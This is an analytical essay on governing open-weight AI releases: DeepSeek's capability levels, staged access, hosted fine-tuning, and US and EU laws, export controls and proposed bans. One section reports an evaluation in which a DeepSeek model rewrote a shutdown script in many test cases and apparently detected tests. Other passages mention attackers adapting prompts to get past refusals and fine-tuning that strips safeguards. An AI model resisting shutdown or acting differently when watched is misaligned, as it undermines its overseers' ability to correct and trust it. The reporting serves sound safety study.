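At L2, DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that still work after release. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the fullest account of the policy, describes filtering the training data, along with model cards, licence terms and monitoring of public reports about released models. Of these, only data filtering makes a downloaded model less capable of harm, and it works much better for biology than for hacking. Licence terms may influence companies with a reputation to protect but will not stop criminals.

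If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent have also recently announced that they will reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models, 观察者网 reports, though this is hard without making the models worse at programming.

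### How a model's level can fall

Suppose DeepSeek has a finished model that scores 60 on a test of hacking. Let *s* be its score, *O* the score of the strongest open-weight model and *F* the score of the leading closed model. The levels are then:

L1 if *s* < *O*; L2 if *O* ≤ *s* < *F*; L3 if *s* ≥ *F*

With invented scores for the other models, half a year might look like this:

| Month | Strongest open-weight model (*O*) | Leading closed model (*F*) | Level of DeepSeek's model (*s* = 60) |
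|---|---|---|---|
| January | 45 | 58 | L3 |
| March | 45 | 72 | L2 |
| June | 63 | 80 | L1 |

In March, another company launches a better closed model, and in June a rival publishes the weights of a strong model. DeepSeek could now release its own model under the ordinary procedure, even though it is exactly as good at breaking into networks as in January.

The change in June is fairly easy to defend, because an abuser could by then download the rival's model instead. The change in March is harder to defend, because the new closed model has its developer's safeguards around it and abusers cannot download it. Publishing DeepSeek's model in March would therefore add as much to what people can do without safeguards as publishing it in January. DeepSeek could reply that defenders now have a stronger model than the attackers, but that helps only defenders who have access to it and have used it.

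The fall to L1 also removes the requirement for a red-line analysis, the part of the policy that does not depend on rivals. One objection is that small steps can then add up to a large risk. DeepSeek does require its assessors to record a model's cumulative as well as marginal contribution to risk, and they could stop a release because of the cumulative contribution. None of the press accounts mentions a cumulative level at which they must do so.

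Real models are also harder to classify than the imagined one, because different tests can put them at different levels. Under these rules, GLM-5.3 would have been L3 on CyberGym, where it scored slightly higher than the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench it would have been L2, since it scored well above Kimi K3 and well below Sol. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers. Experts can reasonably decide that building exploits matters more than triggering known flaws, but this discretion would also let a company choose the test that gives the more convenient level.

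Careless testing can also lower a model's level. If DeepSeek's staff make little effort to get the model's best performance, it may score 55 when its real ability is 65, and be rated L1 in June instead of L2. A developer that wants to publish the weights therefore has a reason to test less thoroughly.

### What changed when Concordia AI switched the safeguards off

A week before the policy appeared, an outside evaluation had shown that a DeepSeek model can behave differently with and without a provider's safeguards. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers five risk areas and compares the model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek commissioned the work, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings.

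One set of tests examined whether the model would interfere with a script meant to shut it down. It rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. Downloaded weights do not include these safeguards.

These percentages may not hold in real use. Concordia AI found that the model often seemed to detect common tests of this kind, including tests of resistance to shutdown, and advises interpreting the results with care. A model may behave better or worse than usual when it detects a test. If it detected the tests equally often in both conditions, the difference between 40% and 12% is more reliable than either figure alone.

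When testers kept adapting their prompts to get round the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The added safeguards improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the subject, with the largest improvement in biology.

Concordia AI judged the model's dangerous abilities weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. That finding would put the model at L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could publish such a model without a red-line analysis or approval from its committee. But Concordia AI also warns that a less capable model is not necessarily less risky to deploy, because it may be easier to misuse. The levels compare ability, so DeepSeek would have to catch such weaknesses in its ordinary assessment.

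### Thinking Machines' stages

Thinking Machines proposes to widen access to its future models in steps, starting with people it has vetted and choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. It argues that the danger of a release depends partly on how well prepared other people are. Defenders have to work with a capable model to prepare for it, but each time access widens, more people could misuse it.

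Thinking Machines explains the purpose of each stage, but not what evidence should allow a move to the next. The evidence suggested here is inferred from those purposes.

| Stage | What it adds | Evidence that could justify going further |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for vetted defenders | Time to find flaws, repair systems and anticipate misuse | Users have installed the most important repairs |
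| Hosted fine-tuning for vetted defenders | Specialised tools that detect or block attacks | The tools work against realistic attacks |
| Access to the model's internals for vetted researchers | Knowledge of how the safeguards fail and what the model can do at worst | Worst-case tests find little added danger |
| Monitored access for the public | Information about how people actually misuse the model | Misuse is rare, or existing defences cope with it |
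| Published weights | Private use and unrestricted modification | None; nobody can reverse this step |

The company compares the first stage to security researchers privately telling a software maker about a flaw before announcing it, and cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example. For fine-tuning, it cites the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. They had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI similarly turned gpt-oss into a filter that sorts content according to a written policy.

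Access to a model's internals can reveal problems that ordinary use does not. Thinking Machines notes that researchers needed to study open weights directly to discover how shallow refusal training is. But giving researchers copies of the weights makes a leak more likely with each recipient, as OpenAI found when it chose partners for GPT-2.

Evidence from monitored public access is likely to be the most misleading, because abusers who can wait for the weights have good reason to avoid a service that keeps records. A low rate of misuse would show that there are few careless or impatient abusers, but little about those who are waiting.

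The stages need not end with publication. Thinking Machines says it might hold a model back and release it later, once defences improve or new evidence appears. It has not decided how to measure society's readiness, how much uncertainty to accept, or what change in a model's abilities or accessibility should halt the process. It plans to publish a more detailed framework with criteria for access and conditions for stopping.

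Inkling skipped most of these stages, because the company thought it added little to what other open-weight models could already do.

### Hosted fine-tuning as a middle step

Hosted fine-tuning falls between ordinary hosted access and published weights. The customer sends training examples to the provider, the provider uses them to adjust a copy of the model, and the customer then uses that copy through an API. On Tinker, Thinking Machines' service, customers can also supply the training program and the formula that scores the model's errors.

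The provider keeps the weights, so it can inspect the training data, filter the fine-tuned model's outputs, and cut off customers who misuse the model. Thinking Machines accepts that misuse could be worse than with an ordinary API, because customers can train a model to do things it would otherwise refuse or do badly, but argues that the risk is still lower than with published weights.

That argument depends on how the provider uses its control. Inspecting the training data is not enough, because even fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken refusals. The provider also needs to test the adjusted copy or filter its answers. If customers can download their adjusted weights, the provider loses control of them just as it would after an open release.

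According to Thinking Machines, hosted fine-tuning offers most of the benefits of openness. This is plausible for a company that wants a model to learn the style of its documents, but it is not true for people who want open weights for privacy or independence from a provider. Thinking Machines runs a hosted fine-tuning service, so it gains if customers see the service as a good substitute for weights.

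Even so, hosted fine-tuning reduces the drawbacks of a long delay. Many people want open weights so that they can adapt a model, and hosted fine-tuning lets them start during the delay. Defenders can also use that time to build better specialised tools than ordinary hosted access would allow.

### Comparing rivals or judging readiness

In the earlier calculation, the value of a delay depended partly on *L*, the month in which someone else publishes an equally capable model, and on *r*, the share of later harm that people prevent by preparing. DeepSeek's levels depend mainly on *L*, while Thinking Machines' stages are meant to depend on *r*. Neither company sets *T*, the length of the delay, in advance.

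DeepSeek's approach can therefore allow a release before anyone has prepared for it. If a rival publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's model can fall to L1 the same day, even if defenders have not repaired any systems. Under the policy, the company should consider a staged release at L2, but the press accounts give no minimum period or number of stages.

Waiting for readiness can instead hold a model back too long. Suppose a developer published a model only after open-source maintainers had patched four fifths of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. At their autumn rate, the maintainers would need almost two and a half years, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. Open-weight models have recently matched leading closed ones on hacking within months, so for most of that time abusers could use another open-weight model.

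Thinking Machines recognises this problem and says the stages must move fast enough that what defenders learn is still useful. In practice the two approaches overlap. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with rival models, and DeepSeek's policy takes into account that open weights help defenders, who can run a model locally and build tools with it.

Outsiders can check DeepSeek's approach more easily. Once the company has published a model, anyone can compare it with the strongest open-weight models of the time and see whether L1 was a fair rating. There is no comparable test of whether society was ready, and people who agree on every fact about patches and attacks may still disagree about whether it was.

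### What would make the rules credible

Both sets of rules are voluntary. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. A company could also use a safety policy as an excuse to stop releasing weights, because keeping them private spares it competition from other hosts of its models. Some software developers feared this when DeepSeek published its policy, although the policy begins by reaffirming the company's commitment to open weights. If companies published their reasons, outsiders could better judge decisions to withhold or release weights.

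DeepSeek's new policy promised more openness than the company had shown before. Chow had earlier reported in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’*, citing an unnamed source, that the company was testing its models for such risks internally, at a time when Chinese developers did not announce the results. Under the new policy, DeepSeek would use the model card for each release to confirm that it had carried out the assessment, summarise the results, including those of outside tests, and explain its decision to publish.

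An L3 model needs a safety margin that DeepSeek has documented internally, but the company does not commit to publishing the full analysis, so the most important judgement would remain private. 程 also asks how DeepSeek will quantify that margin. METR made a similar complaint about OpenAI's unpublished thresholds for gpt-oss. If a company publishes a limit in advance, outsiders can see when it moves the limit.

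DeepSeek's policy keeps the teams that evaluate models organisationally independent of the teams that release them. An ethics committee makes the final decision on L2 and L3 models. It has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek can invite outside experts when it considers this necessary. Because the committee is made up of employees, it is less likely to stop a release that the company's leaders badly want than to stop a colleague's mistake.

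Outside evaluation is a stronger check, and Concordia AI's report includes findings that DeepSeek probably did not welcome. But Concordia AI also helped write the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, and DeepSeek paid for the evaluation. The testers had only API access, so they could not fine-tune the weights to test how someone might misuse them. They published the report in late November, apparently more than three months after the version they tested came out. Such an evaluation would be a better check if it took place before a release and DeepSeek had agreed in advance which results would stop it from publishing the weights.

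Companies can also change their own rules at any time, and DeepSeek needed no one's permission to take its policy offline. If it kept every version public and explained each change, outsiders could at least tell which rules had applied to a particular model. Thinking Machines has fewer rules to change because it has not yet said what would stop a release.

A company could best show that its rules matter by withholding a model it would otherwise have published and disclosing the test result that led it to do so. Thinking Machines' wait before publishing the smaller Inkling is not an example, because the tests did not change its plans. DeepSeek will face a comparable test of its rules when one of its models reaches L2 or L3.

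## Government options: approval before release, export controls and bans

Governments have the most influence over open weights before a developer publishes them. Until then, a law can require tests, delay publication or forbid it. Afterwards, a law can still regulate companies that host or use the model and punish people who misuse it, but it can't control the copies on private machines. In 2024, NTIA advised the US government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. Since then, the gap in hacking ability between these models and the best closed ones has narrowed to months, and some officials now favour restrictions.

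| Option | Position in early December 2026 | Effect once weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Three US proposals, none of them law | None on existing copies |
| Duties on developers | Law in the EU; narrower laws in three US states | Fines and warnings, but no real recall |
| Export controls | US controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | May slow the training of later models |
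| Bans on use | US officials considered one in July | Law-abiding companies stop using the model |
| Measures outside the model | Proposals for repairs and biodefence | Same protection against every model |

### Approval before release

Three proposals in the US Congress would let the government block a dangerous model. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal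 safety standards.

Hashim and colleagues describe these powers as applying to a model's release or deployment, and mention no separate step for its weights. That step would be important for a delayed open-weight release. Suppose a regulator approves a hosted model because filters and monitoring keep the risk acceptable. If the approval covers the model in general, the developer could publish the weights two weeks later without new approval, and people could then run the model without the protections that justified the original decision. DeepSeek's policy requires separate approval for each channel, and a law could do the same.

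The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a framework covering catastrophic risks, the cybersecurity of their weights, and how they decide on deployment, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The government could issue emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Such an order could stop a planned publication of weights, but if it came after publication, copies would remain in circulation even if the developer fully complied.

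In July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a House bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. The bill has the same problem, because this power works only on hosted models.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* counts a developer's later fine-tuning towards the amount of computing that brings a model under the law. This suits open-weight models well, since a model can improve through post-training alone. Z.ai, for example, attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training.

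Timing is the main weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only 18 months after the bill became law. By then, if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, they would match closed models released 11 to 14 months after enactment.

### Foreign developers

A US regulator cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A US law could delay American releases, but the delay stops helping once a rival abroad publishes an equally capable model, as in the earlier delay calculation.

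MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that the United States could make safety testing a condition of market access for every model, foreign or domestic. He thinks this would also give the United States more leverage in talks with China. The two countries already cooperate against online scam centres and child abuse networks, and he expects that they could also cooperate on AI where their shared interest is narrow and technical.

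Market access probably matters to companies like Z.ai and Moonshot, which sell hosted services and also publish weights. But a government cannot use it to influence a developer that does not need American customers. Dario Amodei also accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons because they threaten China too.

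### The US review that leaves open models out

The White House already runs a testing programme without a new law. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 (Akin Gump, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*), and in August officials completed a framework for testing models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, says that officials ask only makers of closed US models with leading hacking abilities to submit them before release. Submission is voluntary, although executives told the Journal that skipping it would be risky. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the system de facto licensing.

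Outsiders cannot check these details because the government had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Later that month, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president presented them as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

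The exemption gives developers an incentive to give up control of their models, because doing so lets them avoid a review. MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet through a configuration error during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should excuse 1.2 from the tests that 1.1 would face. However, Ramkumar reports that Meta might not have to submit its closed models either, which makes the example less clear-cut.

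A regulator could require developers to test open-weight models with the refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This would answer a common defence of the exemption, that testing an open-weight model is pointless when anyone can remove its safeguards. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also weaken closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. MacCarthy is right about that but understates the difference, since the provider of a closed model can still filter its answers and close accounts.

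Anthropic wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for less capable ones from startups and universities. Amodei argues that tests should determine whether open models add risk and whether developers can reduce it. But a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked in October, and Hashim (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim also argued that the bill could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

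### Duties on developers in Europe and the US states

The European Union already has binding rules. Its AI Act excuses developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, but not if a model poses "systemic risk". Even developers who publish the weights of such a model must evaluate it (including with adversarial tests), reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

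The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations for training. A common rule of thumb estimates that number from the size of the model and the amount of text:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* on 550 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, less than 1/400 of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. A fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to a model's capability as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less computing. The European Commission can therefore designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

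A Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. Developers who sign it agree to test a model about as skilfully as a realistic abuser would, and to use safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model. The Code lists keeping the weights private at first as one possible safeguard. A realistic abuser of an open-weight model can train the refusals away, so a developer could hardly meet these expectations by testing only the version it publishes. The Code therefore comes close to requiring a test with every safeguard removed, though it does not prescribe one.

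Enforcement is harder because the European Commission can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model from the market, but withdrawal doesn't remove copies already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also warns of a two-tier system in which closed models get rigorous scrutiny and equally capable open ones get very little. It suggests that the EU's planned network of model evaluators develop methods specifically for open weights.

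California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international rules and finds that nearly all of them require developers to protect weights against unauthorised access. This helps during a release delay, because theft of the weights would end the hosted period early.

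Incident reporting is less effective for open-weight models. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but a developer cannot report what happens on private copies. Hosting companies, victims and police could report some of these incidents instead.

### What export controls can still reach

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. They suit physical goods and closely held secrets, but they cannot keep model weights from spreading abroad once the weights have been published.

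*The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, explains that a US rule of January 2025 covered advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models, but excluded weights that a developer had published. The post calls this a paradox because the rule controlled the models that were already hardest to get. The government began to rescind the rule in May 2025.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its hosted models Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time and so disabled both models worldwide. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed*, this was the first time the government had treated a leading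 AI model itself as a controlled item, rather than the chips it depends on.

The legal basis for the controls was uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the question of whether a company has exported anything when someone abroad sends a question to a model and gets a reply, but the weights never leave the company's servers. The courts did not have to settle the matter then, because the government lifted the controls and the models came back after about two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

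Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 four days after the Commerce Department's order. The government could take two American models offline with a letter, but it had no comparable way to withdraw the Chinese one. A commentary in Lawfare objects that restricting American hosted models drives users to open alternatives, which is a serious drawback for ordinary customers. But the restricted models were stronger at hacking, so the order could still have kept some of that ability from abusers, while also taking it from defenders.

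Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the United States has applied them to chips, chipmaking machines, remote access to computing power and, since June, closed models. Controls on the first three cannot recall a published model, but they can make it more expensive to train the next one or to run many copies of a large one.

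In the delay calculation, chip controls are meant to lengthen *L*, the time before a rival publishes an equally capable model. With the invented numbers used there, a closed model's safeguards avoid 9 units of harm a month, so two more months of lag would avoid another 18 units, provided the leading developer keeps its own weights private. Chip controls and a policy of keeping the strongest models closed therefore support each other, because there would be no lag to lengthen if American developers published those models at once.

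Amodei supports strict chip controls, mainly because he fears that an authoritarian government could gain military superiority through AI. He considers any effect of the controls on misuse of open weights indirect. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes abandoning export controls, arguing that they miss their aims and have serious unintended consequences. The short lag in hacking ability somewhat supports this view, but nobody knows how long the lag would have been without the controls.

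Two kinds of evasion, smuggling and distillation, also weaken export controls. Amodei calls smuggling rampant. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had been unaware of it, Hashim and colleagues report. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones, and wants the government to act against companies that do it on a large scale.

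Export controls on the open models themselves would be much less precise. A 2025 Just Security article argues that they would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would defeat the purpose of open access. They would also do little about misuse inside the United States. The article recommends judging each model separately instead.

### Proposals to ban Chinese open models

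In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had just approached the performance of leading American models at much lower cost. The administration was also weighing sanctions on Chinese companies it accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In September, Lawfare described a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying sanctions were "on the table".

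Technology companies answered the reports with the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It had 77 signatories on 24 July, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and later more than 230. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed, as did Google and OpenAI, although the last two sell access to closed models. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

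Amodei denied this on 27 July, writing that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He thinks such models may carry a higher risk than closed ones, but argues that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce that risk, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing a model. He says such a ban would mostly protect US AI companies from competition.

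This argument is convincing when applied to a ban that covers only use. A criminal group with a copy of GLM-5.3 would ignore the ban, while a hospital or a startup would obey it and lose the model. The ban would also hurt defenders, some of whom have relied on Chinese models, as Hugging Face did after its breach.

A ban on hosting would apply to the data centres that large models need. MacCarthy points out that US law can bind download sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He compares such a ban to gun control and laws against child abuse images, which governments enforce even though some people break them. He argues that if dangerous models were available only on hidden sites, most companies and ordinary users would avoid them.

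The comparison holds for casual abusers, who often give up when something becomes inconvenient. It is weaker for skilled ones, who can use file-sharing networks, rent computers abroad or run a smaller model at home. MacCarthy proposes banning only models that have failed a safety assessment, which would do much less damage than banning every Chinese model. A test result is a better reason for a ban than country of origin, since an American model with the same abilities would be just as useful to an abuser.

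### Openness in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* proposes making openness depend on demonstrated safety. Developers could publish less capable models freely, while more capable ones would need stronger evidence before each wider release. Government institutes would define the risk thresholds and the tests. A developer might then present a safety case, a structured argument linking specific safety claims to evidence.

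The proposal responds to an inconsistency between companies. In 2025 Anthropic applied extra caution to Claude Opus 4 because of a possible risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That decision did not bind DeepSeek, which published an updated R1 with few restrictions. R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on a collection of general benchmarks. Those scores do not show that it was as dangerous in biology, and nobody had applied a common test that could have settled the question.

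Tiers would improve on a fixed delay because the wait would end when the evidence was good enough. Governments would still have to decide what evidence is enough, a problem Thinking Machines has not yet solved for its own stages. Formal international standards could help, but *Beyond the Binary* concedes that standards bodies work slowly compared with AI development, and suggests that safety institutes take intermediate steps. It also notes that the institutes have different priorities. If each country set its own tiers, a developer could publish first in the most permissive country, and the weights would reach all the others within minutes.

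### Who gains from restrictions

Rules on open weights can also concentrate power. A company with thousands of employees can more easily pay for evaluations and lawyers, and wait a year for approval, than a university can. If only a few companies may offer capable models, everyone else depends on their prices, rules and decisions about who gets access. *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post in favour of open weights, asks whether restrictions would make AI safer or mainly strengthen the largest laboratories.

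The secret White House framework gives some reason for this worry. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview that big companies received. The framework exempts their models for now, but these developers have little say over rules that may later apply to them. Publishing the framework would fix part of this problem without reducing safety.

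A high threshold would address more of the concern, because a rule limited to the most capable models would exempt most universities and small companies. That is why Amodei and the Obernolte-Trahan version of the FRONTIER Act both focus on the largest developers or strongest models. Some of the concern would remain, since users of every size may want to run a top model privately and could not do so if the government blocked its publication.

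There is also a strategic case for American open models. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and startups cannot build a leading model themselves, and many cannot afford to depend on closed ones. If American companies stopped publishing weights, these users would probably turn to Chinese models, and Chinese progress would continue. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for American open weights, which would protect developers from some liability if they meet set conditions.

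Such a safe harbour could improve safety if its conditions required lasting safeguards, such as filtering biology data from training and testing models with their refusals removed. Many users would then run a safer model, and accidents and casual misuse might fall. Determined abusers would still choose the most useful model, so a safer American model offers little protection against them while a more dangerous one is available. Paying developers to publish safer models therefore works best alongside testing of the strongest models.

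### Protection that does not depend on the weights

Governments can also reduce the damage a model could do, whoever uses it. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, contains several such measures. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that open-source maintainers could get funding and controlled access to leading models to find and patch flaws. The draft would also extend a cyber threat information-sharing law until 2035 and require officials to contact small and rural operators of essential services about threats and available help.

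These measures address some of the weaknesses that Project Glasswing exposed. The funding would help most if maintainers could use it to pay people to check and repair flaws, and the outreach could lead more small operators to install the repairs. The draft's prospects depend partly on an unrelated dispute over its three-year block on state laws about developing AI models.

OpenAI has proposed a broader, government-wide resilience strategy covering computing, biodefence and cybersecurity, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The plan would also override state laws, so it would relieve OpenAI of some rules as well as protect the public.

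For biology, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA. Before making a sequence, the supplier compares it with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Someone with instructions still needs the material, so the check works equally well whether the instructions came from a hosted model, an altered open one or a textbook. For screening to work, nearly every supplier worldwide has to take part, because an abuser needs only one that does not check.
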